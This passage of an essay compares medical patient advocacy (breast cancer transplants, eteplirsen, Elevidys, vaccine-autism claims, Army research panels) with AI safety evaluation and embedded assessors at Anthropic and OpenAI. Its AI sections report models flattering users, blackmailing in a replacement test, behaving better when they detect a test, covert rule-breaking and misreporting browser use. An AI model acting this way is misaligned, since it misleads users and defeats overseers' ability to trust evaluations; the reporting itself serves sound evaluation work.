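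The state laws may have mattered less than the lawsuits. A survey of the ten Massachusetts institutions that performed the transplants found no significant increase in transplants because of that state's law, CancerNetwork reported. Cancer specialists also helped create the demand. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a history of the episode, said in Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* that they had legitimised the treatment long before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Hospitals could also make a lot of money from it.

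The number of breast cancer patients having transplants rose from about 522 in 1989 to about 4,000 in 1994. Estimates of the total vary widely, partly because hospitals reported to the transplant registry voluntarily. Rettig estimated about 30,000 women, while Mello and Brennan (2001), in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant*, counted more than 41,000 patients in the 1990s.

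### Why the answer took so long

The National Cancer Institute was sponsoring three randomised trials that needed about 2,000 women in total. If half were to have transplants, the trials needed about 1,000 transplant patients, as many as were having the treatment every three months in 1994. Not every patient would have qualified, but there was no shortage of women having transplants.

Too few women were willing to let chance decide whether they had a transplant. Two of the three trials were recruiting at about half the expected rate, and the institute had closed a fourth for lack of participants. Only about 5% of the breast cancer patients who had transplants were in the randomised trials. A woman whose doctor had told her that a transplant was her best hope had little reason to risk being assigned to the comparison group when her insurer would pay for a transplant outside the trial.

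A friend of the breast cancer advocate Musa Mayer went to court for a second transplant after her first had failed. The judge, who had survived cancer himself, ruled in her favour. She died six months later from the damage the treatment had done to her bone marrow. In *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (2005), Mayer blames oncologists, hospitals and the press, but she was most disturbed by her fellow advocates, who had in effect sabotaged the trials by winning broad access to the treatment.

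According to Mayer, the National Breast Cancer Coalition was the only one of the breast cancer groups that refused to fight for access to an unproven treatment, and many people thought its position rigid and uncaring. The coalition did lobby assertively on other issues.

### What the trials showed

In April 1999 researchers released the results of five trials. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* summarised them:

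| Trial | Women | Transplant group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 154 | 17% died | 35% died |
| Scandinavia | 525 | 40 died | 40 died |
| US, cancer that had spread to bones or organs | 553 | 32% alive after three years | 38% alive after three years |
| France | 61 | 29.8% alive after five years | 18.5% alive after five years |
| US, cancer that had spread to lymph nodes | 783 | 68% alive after three years | 64% alive after three years |

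The French trial was so small that luck could explain the difference. Only the South African researchers reported a clear survival benefit, and investigators later determined that the lead researcher had made up the data. He had also made up the results of an earlier trial, published in 1995, that had helped persuade doctors and patients that the treatment worked.

Advocates drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Fran Visco, president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, recommended that women not try the treatment. Susan Braun, who ran the Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, said it would be "irresponsible" for insurers to change their policies because of these studies, though she also wanted them to support more trials. A year later, the National Cancer Institute (2000) surveyed 925 women aged 35 to 74 and found that they still tended to believe in transplants.

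Use of the treatment fell anyway. *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) found that a year after doctors presented the trials at their annual meeting in May 1999, transplants had fallen below 20% of their peak. Hospitals that had taken part in the trials were slower to stop than others. Howard and colleagues suggest that some doctors had built careers on the procedure, although some of the later patients were in trials that were still running.

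The fullest analysis came twelve years after those first results. *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011) combined the records of 866 women from six randomised trials, all with cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. The median time before a woman's cancer grew or she died was 11 months in the transplant group and 8.3 months in the other group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Median survival was 2.16 years in the transplant group and 2.02 years in the other, a difference of about seven weeks that could have been due to chance. Transplants therefore looked more effective when judged by how long they held back the tumour, a common surrogate in cancer research, than when judged by survival.

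Matthews and Iltis contrast this with the compromise over AIDS drugs, under which researchers kept collecting data. Judges had to decide each woman's case on the evidence available at the time, and could not order the research that would have settled the question.

### Eteplirsen

The FDA did have that power over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with Duchenne make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. They usually need a wheelchair by their teens, and many die in their twenties. Eteplirsen helps cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and make a shortened form of the protein. The drug could suit about 13% of patients.

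Sarepta Therapeutics, the drug's maker, based its application largely on a trial of 12 boys. Four took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all of them got the drug. Sarepta sought accelerated approval using a surrogate endpoint, the amount of dystrophin in the boys' muscles.

Estimates of how much eteplirsen raised dystrophin depended heavily on the method of measurement. Sarepta reported that the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin had risen from 1.1% to 17.4% after 180 weeks, but that method counted a fibre as positive if it held any trace of the protein. The amount of dystrophin had risen by only 0.93% of the normal level. In a second study, which the FDA watched more closely, the rise was between 0.22% and 0.32%. These figures come from *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief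 scientist, who noted that so small a rise could be statistically significant without implying that it helped patients.

On 25 April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers heard from 52 speakers, most of them patients, relatives and other supporters of Sarepta's drug. "FDA, please don't let me die early!" one boy told them (Mukherjee, 2016, *This Rare Children's Disease Drug Is Pitting Patients Against the FDA*). The panel then voted seven to six that Sarepta had not shown enough dystrophin to make a benefit likely. *Another Fatal-Disease Drug in Limbo*, in The Scientist, reports that the panel also voted seven to three, with three abstentions, against finding the drug effective.

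Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed the application, formally appealed her decision. He did not think the increase in dystrophin was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", which is the legal test. Borio's board found that the agency had heard Unger out properly but urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to have the science re-examined. Califf said he lacked the expertise to overrule Woodcock and deferred to her, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 19 September.

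### What waiting costs

There were serious arguments for approval, as well as pressure from a weeping audience. Both the FDA and Sarepta considered the drug safe. Woodcock told the April meeting that rejecting a drug that turned out to work could greatly harm patients, as RAPS (2016), a professional body for regulatory staff, reported. Some specialists agreed with the families. In July, Duchenne doctors at UCLA (2016) wrote to Woodcock that the evidence was sufficient and that the delay worried them.

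Families were also right that delay does harm. A boy with Duchenne loses muscle that no later drug is likely to restore. If a company takes nine years to finish a trial, a boy who was five at the start will be fourteen at the end and probably no longer able to walk. For him, an FDA decision to wait for more evidence has the same effect as a refusal.

The history of gefitinib, an earlier lung cancer drug, supports both sides. In 2002 the FDA's advisers backed accelerated approval because tumours had shrunk in about 10% of patients. Mayer, who by then advised the agency as a patient representative, describes an emotional meeting at which people said they were alive because of the drug. In the confirmatory trial, patients as a whole did not live longer, and the FDA largely took gefitinib off the market. But other researchers found that most of those who responded to the drug had a particular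 mutation, so the people at the meeting may well have been right that it was keeping them alive. In 2015 the FDA approved gefitinib again, for patients with such mutations.

The argument for early approval therefore depends on someone later finding out whether the drug works, and for whom. For eteplirsen, the FDA asked only for a study of whether higher doses worked better, according to BioPharma Dive (2025). But Sarepta had to run a confirmatory trial of two related drugs, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, which it had also sold under accelerated approval. In November 2025, the company announced that after 96 weeks, boys who took them did not climb four steps significantly faster than those on placebo.

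Sarepta's chief executive blamed the pandemic, which had made boys miss doses and kept them indoors, and said the results still tended to favour the drugs. The company applied for full approval rather than withdrawing them. The FDA has accepted the applications and aims to decide by 28 February 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026). Sarepta's four Duchenne products had brought in nearly $2 billion in 2024, so it had little reason to hurry to get an answer that might end those sales.

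### Relyvrio and Elevidys

The case of Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, ended better, though not for the patients. In a 24-week trial of 137 people run by its maker, Amylyx, those on the drug declined by about 2.3 points less than the others on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities. The FDA's advisers voted six to four against the drug in March 2022. After ALS groups campaigned hard, the agency called an unusual second meeting in September, where the advisers voted seven to two in favour.

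At that meeting, an FDA official asked what Amylyx would do if its larger, ongoing trial failed. One of the company's chief executives promised to take the drug, Relyvrio, off the market. The FDA gave it full approval later that month. In March 2024 the company reported that the drug had done no better than a placebo among 664 people followed for 48 weeks, and in April it withdrew the drug.

Patients had hoped for and paid for a drug that did not work, at a list price of about $158,000 a year. But they also got a clear answer within 18 months. This was possible because the trial had begun before the drug went on sale, so easy access could do less damage to the trial, and because the company had said publicly what result would make it stop selling the drug.

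Nobody got such a promise from Sarepta over Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne, which costs $3.2 million for a single infusion. In June 2023 Peter Marks, then the head of the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, overruled his reviewers and granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five. That October Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of 125 boys had found no significant difference between the treatment and placebo on the main measure of movement after a year. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again, citing better results on secondary measures, and extended the approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk.

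In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy. The FDA asked the company to stop all shipments in July, and it at first refused. At the end of the month the agency let shipments resume for boys who could walk, and in November it restricted the approval to them. Eteplirsen's supporters could argue that a weak drug did little harm, but that argument is much weaker for a treatment that can kill and that leaves most patients with antibodies that rule out a similar gene therapy later.

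### How often companies confirm the benefit

In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, companies had shown that 20 of them (43%) lengthened survival or improved quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, because it often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Companies had withdrawn ten.

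The other drugs may have a benefit that nobody has measured. But a patient who took one of these drugs in its early years had less than an even chance that later trials would show it to help. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third of them past their deadline. Congress responded that December with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval.

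For the rarest diseases, FDA policy has since moved towards accepting less evidence. In September 2025 the agency said that a single trial, even one without a separate comparison group, could be enough for some genetic diseases with very few American patients, generally under 1,000, if other strong evidence supported it. Two months later its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to a patient's own mutation. Doctors in Philadelphia had recently treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for him alone, which could not be tested in a randomised trial. The FDA published draft guidance on the route in February 2026. But the agency has not been consistently lenient. In November 2025 the company uniQure said that the FDA no longer thought it sufficient to compare patients on uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease with records of untreated people.

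### Vaccines and autism

Patients who demanded transplants or eteplirsen wanted treatments that might have worked, whereas parents who blamed vaccines for autism kept campaigning after researchers had repeatedly tested the claim and found it wrong.

The claim that vaccines cause autism spread after 1998, when Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a paper about 12 children in *The Lancet*. For most of the children, a parent or doctor had linked the symptoms to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. A lawyer preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In the United States, some parents suspected thimerosal, a vaccine preservative containing mercury. They did much of what the AIDS activists had done. They taught themselves toxicology, published a paper comparing autism with mercury poisoning, testified to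 Congress and won places on a federal committee that advises on autism research.

Advocates' suspicion that vaccines caused autism was reasonable enough to test. By 2001 manufacturers had removed thimerosal from routine childhood vaccines in the United States, apart from some flu shots, yet autism diagnoses kept rising. Anders Hviid and colleagues studied 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that those who had received the measles vaccine were, if anything, slightly less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not.

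As with the transplants, the advocates split. Alison Singer, the mother of an autistic daughter, resigned from the charity Autism Speaks in 2009 because she thought that more studies of vaccines would take money from research that might help. She then founded the Autism Science Foundation. Other campaigners moved on to blaming other things, such as aluminium or the total number of shots, and no result would have made them stop.

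The movement gained power in February 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years promoting the claim that vaccines cause autism, became US health secretary. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. His new committee heard a presentation on thimerosal by Lyn Redwood, one of the parents who wrote the mercury paper, and voted against using flu vaccines that contained it. In November the CDC changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim".

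In January 2026 the CDC, which had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, cut that number to 11. The same month, Kennedy filled the autism research committee with new members, several of whom shared his views. In March a federal judge suspended the new vaccine schedule and many of Kennedy's appointments to the vaccine committee.

Research funding shifted too, though with less obvious damage. In September 2025 NIH awarded about $50 million to 13 projects on the causes of autism, many of them on how genes and the environment interact. Independent scientists thought well of several of the teams. The greater harm may be the time researchers and officials have spent, over more than twenty years, re-examining a question they had already answered.

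These parents and the families at the eteplirsen hearing knew their children first-hand and deserved sympathy, but officials cannot determine from either whether a causal claim is true. A movement that gets everything it asks for may never have to find out whether its claims are true. Treatment activists such as Spencer Cox changed their demands when trial results contradicted them. The National Breast Cancer Coalition avoided getting ahead of the evidence by waiting for the trials.

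### A test score as a surrogate

AI safety advocates often ask for more testing before release. But a test score is a surrogate endpoint, so a campaign could win compulsory tests without making anyone safer.

Developers score a model's replies to ordinary prompts. They may also ask it to help make a weapon, or put it in charge of a simulated company to see whether it breaks the rules. They use the score as a proxy for how the model will behave with real users. But training can raise the score without changing that behaviour, just as the heart drugs suppressed irregular beats without saving lives.

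OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. Users soon found that the model praised terrible ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training, and people often give a thumbs-up to flattery.

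Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In June 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that several leading models resorted to blackmail in most runs of a test that placed them in a fictional company and threatened them with replacement. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. An advocate who quotes the blackmail rate as if it described ordinary behaviour makes much the same mistake as the doctors who relied on early transplant studies.

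### Models that recognise a test

A patient's CD4 count stays the same whether or not the patient knows about the trial, but a language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evidence of this change in behavior has grown quickly.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from each, and asked models to identify the tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

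Recognising a test is also associated with better behaviour. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real. This is only a correlation, and the runs in which the model was suspicious may have differed in other ways.

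In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed such thoughts from its written reasoning, covert behaviour rose, and when they added them, it fell. So part of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested, and nobody could say exactly how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

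The same month, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of its automated auditor's conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though it generally stayed below that of earlier models. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the researchers having found the right patterns.

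By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was making the results harder to interpret. Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release that February but gave no formal assessment. The model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review published that month, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This doesn't prove that models are hiding bad intentions, since they may have learned to be cautious when a situation looks artificial. In either case, their test scores are a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

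### What would count as a confirmatory trial

The closest thing to a confirmatory trial would measure what a model does after release against a standard the company set beforehand. The company could give a new model to a randomly chosen share of its users while the rest kept the old one. Companies already run such comparisons to see which version people prefer. They could instead count harms, such as an AI agent deleting files without permission or misreporting what it has done.

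If a model passes 1,000 tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, an agent that handled ten million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, researchers would have to check about three million tasks and find no failures. A laboratory test is unlikely to be that big. A popular product handles that many tasks in hours, but researchers using its data would have to spot the failures and protect users' privacy.

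In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that falls between a test and a trial. They took real conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The model had little way of distinguishing these conversations from live use. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then gave the user the impression that it had looked something up, a behavior no one had thought to test for. The method is less suited to long tasks in which the model acts on the world, because the researchers must simulate what happens after each action.

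Some harms, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, are too serious to use as an endpoint. Researchers can still check whether safety tests predict lesser failures, which would give some reason to trust them on the serious ones. They could compare past models' test scores before release with their records afterwards, much as TAG checked CD4 counts against survival. They would need both sets of figures from the labs, including those for models that turned out badly.

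AI safety advocates could ask for that comparison now, and for a promise like the one the FDA got from Amylyx. Before releasing a model, a company would say which result in real use would make it withdraw the model, who would measure that result, and by what date. The promise would be most useful if the measuring began before the model went on sale, while the company still had something to gain by agreeing.

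## Seats on the panels that choose and oversee research

An AI company that promises to withdraw a model if something goes wrong can also decide whether something has gone wrong, unless an outsider has a right to see the data. American patients have had similar rights in medical research for more than thirty years. Some of the strongest belong to breast cancer survivors, who help the US Army decide which scientists to fund.

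### How the Army came to fund breast cancer research

Early in 1992 the National Breast Cancer Coalition, then about a year old, held hearings to ask scientists how much more money they could use well. The coalition arrived at a figure of $300 million a year, about twice what the National Cancer Institute was spending on the disease, and presented it to Congress.

A 1990 budget law had set separate ceilings for defence and domestic spending, so savings on weapons could not pay for research at NIH, the obvious place for it. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa, who had lost two sisters to breast cancer, proposed transferring money from the Pentagon to domestic programmes, but the Senate refused. The Army, however, already had $25 million for research on breast cancer screening and diagnosis, and any increase in that sum would count against the defence ceiling. Congress appropriated $210 million for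 1993, and an increase at the National Cancer Institute brought the coalition close to its target.

The Army had no system for judging thousands of breast cancer proposals, so it asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to design one. Unlike NIH, the Army had few scientists who depended on its grants, so advocates could ask for panel seats before anyone else had taken them.

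### Two stages of review

The Institute of Medicine's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997) describes how the programme chose which research to fund in its first years. Panels of specialists scored each proposal for scientific merit, much as NIH study sections do. A single Integration Panel then compared the best proposals from all the panels and recommended which to fund. Scientific excellence came first, but if there was money for only one of two excellent proposals, the Integration Panel was supposed to pick the one that better fitted the programme's goals.

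The Army office that runs the programme, the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP), still reviews proposals in two stages. According to CDMRP, a high score in the first stage does not guarantee a grant, because the second panel also considers a project's likely impact and the mix of work the programme is funding.

The Integration Panel, which first met in September 1993, included advocates. In 1995 the Army also put two consumer reviewers (patients or advocates who score proposals alongside scientists) on each first-stage panel. That year's 42 panels had 560 scientists and 85 consumers, and all the consumers were women. A patient organisation had to nominate each consumer.

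Each consumer received about 15 proposals at random and presented her comments to the panel. The scientists took about ten each, and only they acted as lead reviewers. Everyone gave a score after the discussion. CDMRP's *Addressing Disparities in Breast and Prostate Cancers* describes consumers as full voting members whose job is to judge whether a study meets the needs of people who have the disease or are at risk of it.

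Many consumer reviewers learned the science from Project LEAD, the coalition's five-day course on genetics, biology and epidemiology, whereas ACT UP's members had needed to write their own glossary. One reviewer, whose story appears in a CDMRP publication, learned to lobby legislators at the coalition's conferences, then took the course and decided to become a consumer reviewer one day.

Other groups can nominate reviewers too. In Pink Fund's *Molly’s Participation in Research Applications* (2020), Molly MacDonald says that the Annie Appleseed Project, another patient organisation, nominated her for that year's $150 million round.

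The coalition still has unusual influence. It lobbies for the programme's budget and trains many of the reviewers, and its president, Fran Visco, has sat on the Integration Panel. Cancer History Project's *Advocacy in Action*, which carries the coalition's account, presents its advocates as a source of accountability and reports that nearly 1,000 survivors have served on the panels. Donald Abrams asked the AIDS activists what right they had to represent everyone else, and the same question applies to these advocates, who are a small and well-trained group.

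### What the consumers' votes changed

Some people worried that consumers would waste the panels' time. Young-McCaughan, Alciati and colleagues studied 202 consumers and 1,182 scientists who served between 1995 and 1997, and asked whether the consumers influenced the other members or made irrelevant comments. The consumers were about five years older than the scientists on average, and all of them were women, compared with 34% of the scientists. A smaller share of the consumers belonged to a racial minority (15.6%, versus 18.3% of the scientists), so adding them did not make the panels more racially diverse.

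In a 2002 paper, Andejeski and colleagues analysed the 1995 votes and found that consumers and scientists scored proposals similarly. Counting the consumers' votes left most final scores unchanged.

Two votes could not have moved a score very far. Suppose that 14 scientists give a proposal an average of 2.0, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and both consumers give it a 1. The average improves to about 1.88. In its first years the programme reviewed more than 7,000 proposals and funded about 800, or one in nine, so a change of that size could win funding for a proposal near the cut-off, but not for one that the scientists thought was bad.

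The similar scores could mean that the consumers deferred to the scientists, or that the scientists listened to the consumers. The panels talked before voting, so a good comment might have changed everybody's score. Researchers could have separated these explanations by leaving consumers off some panels at random, but in 1995 every panel had them. Young-McCaughan and colleagues also warned that people may behave differently when they know somebody is studying them.

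### The second panel had more power

The Integration Panel could change what kind of research scientists proposed. The original 1993 plan set aside at least $132 million for conventional grants like those NIH gave, and no more than $4.5 million for speculative ideas with little preliminary data. For 1996 the panel dropped the conventional grants and put $40 million into speculative ideas. Applicants could describe their idea in as few as five pages instead of 17, and they did not need pilot data. First-stage reviewers had to judge originality before anything else.

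The panel reasoned that the National Cancer Institute would keep funding conventional work, especially in genetics, so the Army's money would do more good elsewhere. A year earlier, it had also favoured neglected subjects such as epidemiology and the psychological effects of the disease.

Some of its members objected that earlier rounds had attracted too few good speculative proposals to justify spending so much on them. Defenders of the conventional grants pointed out that important clinical and epidemiological studies cost more than $300,000, the limit for a speculative award.

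People with seats on the panel made this change in the direction of research. The panel also included scientists and doctors, so the advocates were not solely responsible. But the advocates who had a say in the call for proposals influenced thousands of applications, while a consumer on a first-stage panel had one vote on each proposal that reached her.

### The 2025 cuts

The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *Department of Defense Breast Cancer Research Program (DOD BCRP) Highlights* lists more than $4.3 billion in funding and 7,358 grants for the programme since 1992. But Congress has to approve the money every year, and in March 2025 it cut the combined budget of the Army's disease programmes by 57%, from about $1.5 billion to $650 million.

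The breast cancer programme lost much less than most, falling from $150 million to $130 million, while Congress gave nothing to the separate programmes for lung, kidney and pancreatic cancer. Robert Cook-Deegan, a health policy scholar, had described a possible reason at a forum more than twenty years earlier. *Cancer Advocates Actively Influence Biomedical Funding*, in Oncology NEWS International, reported his remark that survivors make very good lobbyists, but people with lung cancer tend to die and "can't come back and lobby". Breast cancer advocates had thirty years of lobbying experience, but one year's cuts can't show whether lobbying saved their programme.

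According to CDMRP, consumer advocates were still members of the second-stage panel when it met in November 2025 and January 2026 to distribute the reduced budget. Their votes on the panel could not prevent Congress from cutting that budget.

### Seats in AIDS trials and at the FDA

How useful a panel seat is to a movement depends on who chooses its holder, what the holder is allowed to see, and whether they can vote and publish what they learn.

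| Seat | Who selects the members | What they see | Do they vote? | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army consumer reviewers | The Army, from patient groups' nominees | Full research proposals | Yes | No, the reviews are confidential |
| AIDS trials network's Community Constituency Group | NIH created the seats for people from affected communities | Trial plans and committee discussions | Yes, as regular committee members | Yes, the meetings were open |
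| FDA patient representatives | The FDA | The briefing papers that the expert advisers get | On most drug committees | They speak at public meetings but must keep trade secrets |

The 22 members of the Community Constituency Group joined the AIDS researchers' committees while trials were still being designed, so they could object to an entry rule before it excluded anyone. Sharp, Ringer and colleagues (2020) recount in *Listening to the Patient* that NIH's trial networks also set up community advisory boards in 1990, nationally and at individual sites. A local board usually has no vote on whether a trial goes ahead, but it can tell researchers what patients will put up with. In one cancer study that Sharp and colleagues describe, advocates persuaded the organisers to take one biopsy of the womb lining a year instead of four, which made the study easier on participants and so made them more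 likely to finish it.

AIDS activists could also criticise NIH in public while they worked with it. In 1992 Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington of TAG published a long critique of how NIH organised its AIDS research. The following year Congress gave NIH's Office of AIDS Research more control over the AIDS budget. TAG had campaigned for this change, which no trial committee had the power to make.

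The FDA's patient representatives advise on a drug later in the process, after the company has finished the trials it is relying on. Their votes can still influence research indirectly, since other companies watch what the committees accept.

The FDA began its patient representative programme in the 1990s, and in 2012 Congress told it to seek patients' views during product development, according to *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* (Kuehn, 2019). In 2016 the agency invited medical device makers to submit studies of which risks patients would accept in return for which benefits. Kuehn found that it had received only about a dozen studies by 2019, and that two of them had substantially affected a decision. Companies were unsure what kind of evidence the FDA wanted or how the agency would use it.

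### METR at Anthropic

In AI, the new seats belong to embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a frontier lab. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before, on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal report as evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not veto it or ask for any redactions.

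Under the new terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no vote on any decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

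METR published its first results on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say which kinds of evidence were missing, so readers knew its conclusions and roughly how much they had to take on trust.

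The evaluators used their freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After METR's findings, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

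In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can take away, and is too close to the people it judges. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

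Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which address only part of it. METR has since shown that it can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic let it in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

Funding is another problem. Anthropic is also bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how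 governments could support embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Expertise and independence are in tension. Breast cancer advocates were clearly independent of the scientists but had to learn the science. The people who can judge a frontier model already know the field, often because they have worked, lived or studied with those who build the models.

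### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic and to public alarm after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

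Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, tests and OpenAI's own use of its models, and check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal an attempt.

METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine what happens inside models during training.

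Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its other results.

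Transluce can publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is still not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom the company has not approved in advance.

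*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people should welcome the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and chose capable partners, but that they plainly fall short of what Altman promised.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor can read files for months and still miss something an engineer could explain in five minutes. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which raised the question of whether employees feel free to give that help.

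OpenAI called the three fired safety researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (SecurityWeek, 2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

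The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers shared, so they can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably punish staff who give away secrets that an evaluator doesn't need. But if the researchers were explaining something METR needed, their colleagues would learn from the dismissals to say as little as possible.

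The terms announced five weeks later make the boundaries clearer, which may protect staff who stay inside them. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a manager's decision would still have to decide whether to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

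### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

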